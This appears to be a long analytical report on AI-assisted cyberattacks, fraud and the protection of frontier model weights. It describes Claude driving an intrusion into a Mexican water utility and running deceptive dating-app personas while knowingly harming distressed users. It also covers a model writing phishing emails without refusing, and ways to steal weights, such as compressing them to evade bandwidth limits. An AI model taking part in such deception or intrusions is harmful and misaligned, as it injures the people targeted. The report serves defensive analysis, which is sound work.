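The most closely studied case is an intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the utility's office network as part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies. The attacker used OpenAI's models as well as Claude, which did most of the technical work. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, is based on more than 350 files from the operation, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. While exploring the network, Claude identified a gateway to the industrial systems, classed it as an important target and tried to guess the password. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no sign that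 the attacker had reached the controls.

This is about the clearest public evidence of uplift in depth. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial systems and no real knowledge of them, but the model supplied both within hours. Yet an ordinary login page stopped the attempt, and Dragos found that the model had contributed no new way of attacking industrial equipment.

Attackers reached controls in the United States that summer. Dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). Water pressure changed in some towns, and officials told residents to boil water as a precaution. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) also describes a British power plant that shut down for four days after a cyberattack, with no effect on the country's wider supply. The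 suspected attackers in both cases had links to Iran.

AI's role in those disruptions is uncertain. In August, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common family of industrial controllers. Such controllers had been involved in the attacks on water systems. The agencies judged the activity to be reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. They did not name the attackers or report any outages caused by the scripts.

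The worst physical damage came from an attack on refrigeration in more than 700 French shops in October. It ruined food and equipment, and some shops reported fires. ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* reports that investigators attribute the attack to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. There was no confirmed evidence that the attackers had used AI, according to Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*. AI could have helped, though. The Israeli security company Claroty used it to reproduce six months of research on industrial cooling systems in 28 minutes. That comparison favors the model, because Claroty's researchers already knew what there was to find.

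The ShinyHunters affiliates got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, but Anthropic mentions no disruption to flights. They also claimed that they could control the current in electric-car chargers at the homes of an energy company's customers. If true, that would go well beyond data theft, but Anthropic does not report that they did so. US authorities are also investigating suspected Iranian attacks on as many as 50 commercial ships, though AI's role in them is unclear.

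Criminals have disrupted hospitals for years. More than 65 cyberattacks disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026, according to a US industry count in The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026). Hospitals diverted ambulances and postponed operations. A criminal group also claimed responsibility for an outage at a Missouri hospital that disrupted patient records and emergency routing. DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri's Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026) says the hospital has not confirmed a ransomware attack, and does not mention AI being used. The industry count starts before capable models were widely available, so hospitals were vulnerable without them.

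The public record on banks consists mostly of warnings and precautions. Officials feared for the financial system after the Mythos announcement, and the US Treasury worked with large banks to patch flaws. Patching made sense whichever model attackers used, because the flaws would have been there for any model to find. In November the FBI warned of a free AI hacking kit that attackers had used against targets including banks. None of this is a documented case of AI-assisted hackers stopping payments or closing a market.

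None of these cases shows a criminal or terrorist group using AI to cut off power or water, either. The attacks that reached physical equipment seem to have come mostly from Iran, while criminals mostly hit records and office computers. The Monterrey case comes closest to an exception, but the attacker is unknown.

### Old crimes, done faster

A sceptic could accept all this evidence and still see nothing new. Anthropic described the attacks in its September report as familiar. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, similarly said in Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* that attackers were not necessarily using new methods, just exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale. On this view, the remedy is to install updates and change default passwords, as security experts have recommended for decades.

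Some figures also support the sceptic. Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times analysis, reports the security company Orange Cyberdefense's counts of cyber-extortion cases. Cases rose from about 1,500 in 2020 to 7,100 in 2025, or about 36% a year. There were about 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of 10,000 for the full year, which would be about 41% more than in 2025. So extortion is growing quickly, but only slightly faster than before. None of the attacks Orange analysed was fully automated.

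When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, so organisations need to install it before attackers can exploit that flaw. A company that installs updates once a month is exposed for at most about five days if attackers need 25 days to turn a fix into an attack, but for up to 26 days if they need only four. Four days is realistic. OKDIARIO reports that an attacker, probably using AI, hit hundreds of organisations within four days of researchers producing working attacks on two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers.

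Speed also matters once an attacker is inside a network. A security team that takes a day to investigate an alarm can stop a thief who needs a week, but not one who needs three hours. Greig quotes Brian Proctor, the head of Frenos, as saying that the barrier "used to be expertise" and is now time. Proctor sells security services, but his point agrees with what Dragos found at Monterrey.

Lower costs also make more targets worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a small firm costs a gang $5,000 in skilled labour and has a one-in-ten chance of yielding $30,000. The gang would lose $2,000 on average. If a model cuts the cost to $500, the same attack earns $2,500 on average, even though the firm's defences are no weaker.

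Google found that the automated tools attack faster but leave traces that make them easier to detect. Defenders can automate as well, and Hultquist thinks they will have to. A cloud company can probably do that, but a water utility will find it much harder because its equipment may be difficult to update and impossible to switch off during the work.

Operators who rush to install updates before attackers can get in may cause the outages they are trying to prevent. Adevărul reports that US officials have linked the rush to install updates to several recent outages, including ones that affected Microsoft services and American air traffic. Microsoft blamed its outage on an internal technical and network-capacity problem. Hospitals in several countries also lost access to bookings, email or patient information, though no attacker was involved.

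## Using AI models for fraud

A fraudster needs someone to believe a lie, rather than a software flaw or a stolen password, so most of what a scam requires from a model is ordinary writing. A request for working attack code is suspicious in itself, but a message asking how someone's weekend went looks innocent even if the sender is using an invented name and having the same conversation with 500 other people. The harm comes from the deceit and the number of people it reaches, which usually can't be seen in a single message.

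Fraud doesn't require rare knowledge, and criminals ran profitable scams long before chatbots. Labour was one of their main limits, because someone had to write to each victim in the right language for weeks. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance-baiting scams, describes compounds where trafficked or coerced workers each manage dozens of conversations at once. A model can do much of that work, so it mainly helps fraudsters operate at a larger scale.

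### From finding victims to moving the money

Models can help scammers sort through stolen data for promising targets. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used a model to profile victims from the logs of data-stealing malware.

Building trust with victims is the most labour-intensive part of fraud, and the part that models have changed the most. In a Cambodia-based romance scam that OpenAI (2025) disrupted, the scammers used ChatGPT to translate messages and write short comments. A year later, other scammers were using models to hold whole conversations autonomously.

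Models also make impersonation easier. The FBI (2026) describes criminals using chatbots to write emails in the style of a company's chief executive, and cloned voices to imitate a relative in distress. Voice cloning usually requires a specialised audio model, so tighter controls on frontier language models would do little to prevent voice impersonation.

AI models make less difference once the victim is ready to pay. A model can produce a fake trading screen showing imaginary profits, but the victim still has to send the money through a bank, a cryptocurrency exchange or some other payment service. The criminals then have to launder it, often through money mules, people who let others pass money through their accounts. AI can also help criminals open new accounts. In a foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that criminals use deepfakes,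 or AI-generated likenesses, to get past identity checks. The claim is plausible, though both companies sell fraud detection.

### A dating-app network, a scam compound and an extortion campaign

A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. Anthropic found over 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 94 for each person. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users for matches and messages once they had used up a quota.

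About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media. These workers wrote little themselves. A small model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one. The studio's software also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. It failed mostly because its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app and nothing within a conversation showed the billing or the deception. But in a few cases, including some where users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and still stayed in character.

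OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a more traditional scam operation, which very likely originated in Cambodia and probably operated in or around Poipet. Its members ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and posed as police officers collecting fines. They used ChatGPT to translate their conversations, write promotional material and produce forged passports and legal notices. The scammers' messages suggest that they may have reached hundreds of targets and that some lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses and does not know the total.

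The Poipet network also used ChatGPT for office work, such as keeping records of workers' debts and fines. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts, so some of the people typing the messages may have been victims too.

Extortion relies on a threat rather than a lie, but it also depends on knowing what will make a particular victim pay. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations within about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data. Claude helped with the break-ins, then analysed the stolen financial records to work out suitable ransoms and wrote notes tailored to each victim. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. Without a model, someone would have had to read all the stolen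 files to find the most damaging material.

### Whether models deceive better than people

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports interviews with 145 scam-compound insiders and five victims, and an experiment comparing an AI agent with human operators in text conversations. Participants trusted the agent more (p = 0.007) and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human operators' requests. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), which reviews the experiment, adds that the conversations lasted a week and that popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting dialogues.

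People risk much less by doing a task in an experiment than by handing over their savings, so the percentages don't predict how many would lose money. The gap also depends on how good the human operators were. But even an agent that only matched them would be useful to a gang, because it can talk to thousands of people at once.

The evidence on single emails is harder to interpret. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found 35 AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. But the model had personalised its emails using public social media posts, and better personalisation went with lower suspicion (a rank correlation of −0.49). A person with the same posts and enough time might have done as well. The group that read the AI emails also scored slightly lower on a test of phishing knowledge (0.51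 against 0.58), which may partly explain the result. Participants only rated the emails, so the study doesn't show how many would have clicked.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and some clicked on the links. Because AI wrote every email, the experiment can't show whether human-written ones would have worked better. It is more informative about safeguards, since Meta AI wrote one of the successful emails without refusing, even though the researchers had stated a malicious purpose.

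### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI added a section on AI to its annual internet crime report in the edition covering 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives total reported losses of $20.877 billion, so the AI-linked share was about 4.3%.

| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | AI-linked losses | AI-linked share |
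|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

Business email compromise usually means tricking a company into paying the wrong account. Voice-cloning scams account for a small part of total losses, despite the attention they get. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses to "distress" calls, in which a supposed relative needs money urgently.

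These shares depend on what victims noticed. The site Shadow AI Watch quotes the FBI as telling The Register that it identifies AI-related complaints from complainants' statements and keywords, and that the true number could be higher. A victim who chatted with a model for a month without realising it was one would not mention AI. SecureWorld therefore calls the $893 million a floor. That is probably right in practice but not strictly true, because a keyword search might also pick up a complaint about a worthless "AI trading" scheme run entirely by humans.

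UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, sorts fraud losses by type of scam and method of payment, but not by whether AI was used. It counted £1.28 billion in losses in 2025, up 4%. Of that, £576 million was authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick the victim into sending the money. Those losses rose 19%. AI may have contributed to the increase, but so may many other things, and victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to report them.

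Estimates of worldwide losses are rougher still. INTERPOL cites the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's estimate of $442 billion, while Nasdaq Verafin puts consumers' losses in 2025 at £430 billion, which is considerably more in dollars. Neither estimate separates AI-enabled fraud from other fraud. INTERPOL (2026) also reports that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. If the best-organised gangs were the first to adopt AI, some of that difference in profit would have existed without AI.

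### Whether securing frontier models would reduce fraud

Protecting model weights from theft would have made no difference in the cases above, because the criminals used hosted services. Better safeguards on those services might reduce fraud, but only if scammers would struggle to find alternatives.

There is some evidence that fraudsters would choose a stronger model even when it is harder to misuse. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British security think tank RUSI, notes that most documented criminal use has involved closed models, even though open-weight ones are easier to misuse. The dating-app studio used Claude for the long conversations and a smaller model to suggest replies, so it seems to have thought the stronger model was worth the trouble of evading Anthropic's restrictions.

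Closed models probably make up most of the reported cases partly because their developers can watch for misuse and publish what they find, while nobody can monitor a model on a gang's own computer in the same way. The studio may also have chosen Claude for several reasons, such as convenience or a cheap reseller.

There is stronger evidence that weaker models are enough for fraud. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites 2024 work by Roy and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 and other popular models of the time could, without a jailbreak, convincingly imitate well-known brands and help phishing pages evade detection. Anyone can now download a much better model than GPT-3.5. Anthropic's September report also found no scams on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The FBI's figures are consistent with a great deal of fraud that needs no model at all, even if they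 miss most uses of AI.

Suppose that AI played a part in 20% of losses, nearly five times the FBI's share, and that safeguards shut all of those scammers out of the leading models. If they could still steal 80% as much with weaker models or human workers, total losses would fall by only 4%. Both percentages are invented for illustration, but the share of these losses that scammers could still cause without the leading models matters as much as the amount of AI-assisted fraud. That share is probably high for text, but it may be lower for long conversations, where a better model could keep more victims engaged.

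Developers that ban scammers' accounts can also share what they learn about an operation, including parts that victims and banks can't see. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after a tip from WhatsApp, and later passed its findings to other companies and the authorities. Anthropic gave Apple and Google details that linked the dating apps to their publishers. Apple and Google can act against the apps themselves, which banning Claude accounts doesn't remove.

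Banks can stop a fraudulent payment whether a person or an AI model wrote the message that prompted it. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze transfers in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and they froze 58% of the money. Someone had reported these cases in time, so the rate for fraud in general must be much lower. The FBI also uses its own investigations to warn people who are still paying. That year it notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed.

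Phone companies and online platforms can intervene before a victim pays. UK Finance describes a system in which mobile networks send banks real-time warning signals, and a trial in which shared intelligence helped a large platform detect 30% more fraudulent adverts. It wants the government to make these industries do more and contribute financially. British banks have to reimburse many victims, so they have an interest in sharing the cost. UK Finance emphasises that 66% of authorised fraud cases begin online, but those cases account for only 32% of losses. Another 17% of cases begin with calls or texts and account for 28% of losses.

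Banks have done best against scams that divert a payment meant for someone else. British losses to scammers posing as chief executives fell to £5.6 million in 2025, and losses to those posing as police or bank staff fell to £55.5 million, even though AI had made impersonation easier. UK Finance attributes the declines to prevention and customer education. One useful measure is checking that the payee name a customer enters matches the name on the account.

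That check doesn't help when the victim intends to pay the scammer. Investment scams cost British victims a record £221.5 million, up 40%, and romance scams a record £39.2 million. A romance scam involves 9.7 payments on average, often starting with small ones that don't look unusual, and people who trust the recipient tend to ignore warnings. AI models are also likely to be most useful in these scams, because they can keep writing to victims for as long as it takes. The dating site or messaging service has the best chance of stopping them early, since it can detect one operator running hundreds of profiles before anyone sends money.

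## Protecting model weights from theft

A group planning something that a hosted service would block has more reason than a scammer to want its own copy of a model. It can download an open-weight model, but it would have to steal a stronger one, and the developer's security would then be the main obstacle.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights sorts its 38 methods of attack into nine categories.

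| Category | Number of methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that the company has not updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a flaw in the login software itself |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
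| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Planting malicious code in machine-learning software |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier that the company trusts |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Only five of the attack methods are specific to AI, and two of those reproduce a model from its outputs without accessing the weights. A bank's security team would recognise most of the methods that are not specific to AI.

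RAND counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needed other methods to steal them. The first step can be very ordinary. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

RAND's feasibility scores roughly reflect the middle of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The experts agreed more about attackers in classes OC1 to OC3 than about states, so the scores are probably more reliable for criminals than for state attackers. They also generally agreed that insiders were a major risk.

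Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. A developer can spend heavily on network security and still lose the weights to a bribed technician, or through a test copy left on a poorly protected machine.

### The five security levels

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match its five classes of attacker. RAND usually placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers had some realistic chance of using the attack method that the defence blocks, meaning a feasibility score above 1. Each level also includes all the defences from the levels below it.

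| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks (OC1) | Standard security products, multifactor login, basic staff training | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers, encrypted storage, logs of sensitive actions, outside reviews | None specified |
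| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Central control of copies, restricted interfaces, approval by several people, an insider programme | Two |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network for storage, verified hardware, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence | Eight |

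The number of security layers matters because any one of them may fail. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer, and the layers are independent, the attacker gets through two layers 1% of the time and four layers 0.01% of the time. Real layers tend to share administrators and suppliers, so adding more helps less than it would if they were independent.

RAND is also more cautious about SL5, its highest security level. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the corresponding class of attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

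The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued about details of SL3, but they disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Much of that dispute matters little to a company worried mainly about criminals.

### What SL3 requires

At SL3, the defender has to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected advantage. The attacker may be an employee, may know of a flaw nobody else has found, or may have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. RAND's main remedy is to reduce the attack surface, which is everything an attacker could reach and try to exploit, for example by running fewer programs on the machine that holds the weights.

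The developer keeps the weights on dedicated machines, controls all copies centrally and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. Guards or locks protect the data centres at all times, and staff sweep the premises for intruders and unauthorised devices. Automated systems monitor for unusual behaviour, and people also review sensitive activity. The developer also sets up honeypots, which are decoys that no legitimate user has reason to access. Suppliers need comparable security, a requirement RAND extends to the air conditioning.

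RAND has since developed its work on SL3 into a standard. The agenda for a US National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop on AI data centres (NIST, 2026) lists a 22 July talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre on the "RAND SL3 Standard". RAND stated that its original 2024 benchmarks were not a complete standard or a way to certify compliance, so people could still disagree about whether a company that met most of them had reached SL3.

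### Fewer copies and fewer people

Researchers and engineers legitimately copy models to test changes, keep backups or run them closer to customers. A thief needs only the least protected copy, so most other defences depend on keeping track of every copy. RAND recommends confining copies to a small number of monitored systems.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes technical controls that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. But a popular service has to run from more than one site, which makes the weights harder to protect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) summarises the company's next report, in which Anthropic expected this problem to grow as it added computing capacity from several providers with uneven security.

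RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If each employee has a 2% chance of leaking the weights, as assumed earlier, cutting the number from 50 to 20 lowers the chance of at least one leak from 64% to about 33%.

Requiring a second person's approval helps more. If a theft needs two willing employees, the chance that a group of 20 contains at least two is about 6%, and they would still have to find each other. Anthropic uses this kind of control for its weights. Two-person approval is weaker in practice than in this calculation, because a busy colleague may approve a request without examining it, or an attacker may have taken over both accounts.

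Most employees who work with a model don't need to read its weights, because they can query it, measure its performance or train it further through a hardened interface. This could settle part of the dispute about how many people should have access to the weights, since hundreds of researchers could use the interface while only a few people administered the machines behind it. Because a flaw in the interface would be very valuable to an attacker, RAND recommends that any code with access to the weights be small, offer only simple operations and use as little outside software as possible, so that it can be checked thoroughly.

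Several of Anthropic's other controls make stolen credentials less useful. Employees log in with physical security keys that don't work on fake login pages, and only approved company devices can connect to systems that hold weights. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Requests from unapproved network locations fail even with valid credentials. These controls are well suited to stopping the criminals described earlier, such as the ShinyHunters affiliates, who mostly started with somebody's password or key.

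### Limiting how fast data can leave

A frontier model takes up terabytes, so its weights take longer to steal than a password. A thief with access to one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of weights who can send out 10 gigabytes a day would need 100 days to steal them. Compressing the file by a factor of k first would reduce this to 100/k days.

A longer theft gives the defender more chances to notice it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) models this with a fixed daily probability of detection, p, so the chance that a theft lasting T days goes unnoticed is (1 − p)^T. The table uses an invented rate of 2% a day.

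| Compression factor | Days to remove one terabyte | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 13% |
| 4 | 25 | 60% |
| 16 | 6.25 | 88% |
| 100 | 1 | 98% |

Developers already compress models two- to fourfold to run them more cheaply. Brown and colleagues report that a thief, who doesn't need the compressed file to run efficiently, could compress them 16- to 100-fold with little loss of ability. This would cut the time needed to steal some models from months to days.

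The lower figure has better support. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to an average of 1.15 bits per weight, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. They call this 16-fold compression, though going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. A model with 7 billion weights did worse, scoring 48.5% on the same test at about 1.5 bits per weight, where guessing scores 25% and the original model scores about 70%. However, the researchers had put much less work into restoring it. The 100-fold figure is an extrapolation. A model with 70 billion weights still closely matched its original weights at very high compression, which suggests that larger models may compress better, but it does not show that a stolen frontier model would still work well.

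Even the better-supported result weakens a defence that relies only on limiting bandwidth. If a thief could compress the weights 16-fold, the developer would have to cut the daily limit from 10 gigabytes to 625 megabytes for the theft to take 100 days again.

How disruptive a strict limit on outgoing data would be depends on what the machines do. A training cluster has little reason to send out large amounts of data, so a limit disrupts its work fairly little. A cluster that serves customers has to send them answers. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives 5,000 words a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, a limit of 10 gigabytes a day would serve around 330,000 users, and 625 megabytes only about 21,000. Images and speech take up far more space than text. This may explain the "heated debate" that RAND reports among its experts about rate limits, which some considered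 cheap and very effective and others considered neither.

Developers have started with the easier cases. In 2025, OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved an internet connection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. In 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

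For clusters that serve customers, a developer can also check that outgoing data consists of the model's answers. Anthropic's safety roadmap, updated in October 2026, describes a prototype that verifies whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. Such a check would make it harder for a thief to disguise stolen data as ordinary answers. The company has also begun signing its internal token traffic to detect tampering, and has so far caught one harmless glitch.

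Brown and colleagues tested defences in the model and preferred forensic watermarking, which leaves a hidden mark in the weights. It takes few resources and is fairly robust, but it only helps the developer trace where a copy came from after a theft. Network measures don't stop someone who walks out with a storage drive, so RAND also includes guards, device searches and rules about who may enter.

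### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit between machines, as long as the thief doesn't have the key. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an attacker who controls the computer can then copy them from its memory.

Confidential computing is meant to protect model weights while they are in use. A protected part of the processor decrypts the weights and does the calculations, and the rest of the machine can access only encrypted data. The hardware can also prove to another computer which software it is running. The owner can then release the decryption key only to approved software on genuine hardware, so even an administrator of the machine shouldn't be able to read the weights.

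RAND's experts overwhelmingly regarded confidential computing as an important next step, although they considered it not yet ready for production in mid-2024. It appears in the SL4 benchmark, so a company could reach SL3 without it. It would still help against criminals, especially where a developer rents its machines. A flaw in the protected hardware or the approved software could defeat it, and it does not protect against an authorised interface that exposes too much.

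### Insiders and outside testing

An insider threat programme is meant to detect both disloyal employees and outsiders using an employee's account. RAND's SL3 combines monitoring with security training and a way for staff to report concerns. Employees know that the company monitors their use of the weights, which may deter some from theft. SL4 adds occasional integrity tests for employees, as well as vetting of investors and others with influence over the company.

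Monitoring staff reduces trust, and limiting what they know can make research harder. The Decoder reports that OpenAI restricted discussion of o1, then unreleased, to staff cleared for the project. This limits what one disloyal employee can take, but it also keeps people from helping with problems they don't know about.

Anthropic's February risk report shows how hard insiders are to defend against. The company said it had designed its protections for most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but it excluded "sophisticated insiders". It defines these broadly, as anyone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new attacks from unknown software flaws.

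Outside testing should show whether these measures work together. RAND introduces external reviews at SL2. At SL3, the developer pays an elite outside team to attack its systems and gives it the designs, the code and some of an employee's access. SL4 adds repeated manual and automated attempts to steal the weights.

AI models have increased how much security testing a company can do. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems by the end of November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this was representative of what AI was finding across the industry. The number doesn't show how many of the issues could have helped someone reach the weights, and it is weak evidence of how many flaws remain. Fixing them was still worthwhile, because a criminal with a capable model could have looked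 for the same problems.

### How well the leading companies protect their weights

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. A Reuters account carried by Daily Sabah attributed the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter and said that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

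Much of the coverage concerned Chinese government hackers, whom SL3 would not be enough to stop. But RAND expects a company at SL3 to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, so a company just below that level still needs stronger defenses against them.

The rating fits what Anthropic has published. RAND includes disgruntled employees among the attackers that SL3 should stop, but Anthropic excludes from its scope many of the employees with the best opportunity. In August the company repeated that sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods were out of scope, and said that no frontier developer could yet stop them. It did not exclude ordinary criminal groups. The criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model failed, which is limited evidence that Anthropic's defences work against some criminals.

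Both companies have been strengthening their security. OpenAI said that protecting its models was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of defence, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic, which has disclosed more, temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy starting in April 2026, and its product teams stopped working on most new features. It also reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating.

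In a post on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next frontier model from November to January. The company has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments. It is also replacing some outside software with its own, which leaves fewer suppliers through which attackers could get in but may introduce new mistakes. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company may extend the delay if the improvements aren't good enough by January.

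The temptation to steal Anthropic's model weights may grow before the company's next broad security target date, July 2027. In its August report, Anthropic argued that stricter customer checks and better defences against copying make other routes to an unrestricted model harder, and so make stealing the weights comparatively attractive.

### Standards for data centres

Security standards would let outsiders compare companies without relying on anonymous descriptions of confidential assessments. Several draft standards exist, but they cover different attackers and different parts of the problem.

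In the summer of 2026, NIST released a draft, SP 800-239, on how AI data centres should protect access, management, computation and data storage. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, says the draft recommends giving users and programs only the access they need and checking them continuously, and discusses confidential computing. The draft leaves buildings, supply chains and personnel to a related project. These are large omissions for weight theft, because they cover the insiders and bribed suppliers that RAND describes. The draft is voluntary for private companies, and NIST accepted comments until 25 September. Wiley Rein expects that it may later appear in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

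*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks by the most capable states. It adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to frontier AI. The June version has 43 controls in ten families and aims for protection by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff because a company has to plan these years ahead. A company can't easily add shielding to a finished building, or replace every chip in it after discovering that a supplier was compromised.

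RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for SL5 centres that run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Running a trained model is more predictable than research, so it should be easier to isolate.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, addresses non-state theft more directly. Companies that sign it must set a security goal that covers, at least, protection against insiders and outside non-state attackers. Its measures for unpublished weights include a register of the devices and places that hold them, encryption, hardened interfaces and limits on access. It also covers staff screening and independent security reviews. These measures overlap heavily with RAND's SL3 measures, but companies have some freedom to use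 alternatives that achieve the same goals.

### Leaks and thefts so far

Public evidence of weight theft is limited. The leaks of Meta's Llama and a Mistral model are weak evidence of whether a criminal could break into a frontier developer today, because both came from people who already had a copy.

The *International AI Safety Report* reported no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year later, ynet notes, the Financial Times report on OpenAI and Anthropic's ratings contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. In April 2026, contractors gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through an API key, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took the weights.

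This record is more reassuring about criminals than about states. A criminal who stole a famous model would probably try to sell it, publish it or demand a ransom, any of which could reveal the theft, while a spy would keep quiet. RAND notes that many advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and officials told its researchers that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

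Criminals have stolen other closely held files from large technology companies. RAND cites the Lapsus$ group, which took source code from Microsoft in 2022. The case shows that a non-state group can get inside a company with a large security budget. Limits on outbound data would have been less help against this theft than against the theft of a frontier model's weights, because source code is much smaller.

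### Whether thieves could run a stolen model

One objection to spending heavily on defence against criminals is that they couldn't use a stolen frontier model, because running it requires expensive hardware. The chips have to hold the model's weights in fast memory, and a high-end chip such as Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of it. A server with eight of these chips has 1,128 gigabytes, so one terabyte of weights would fill almost all of it. The model also needs memory for each conversation, so a second server would provide more room.

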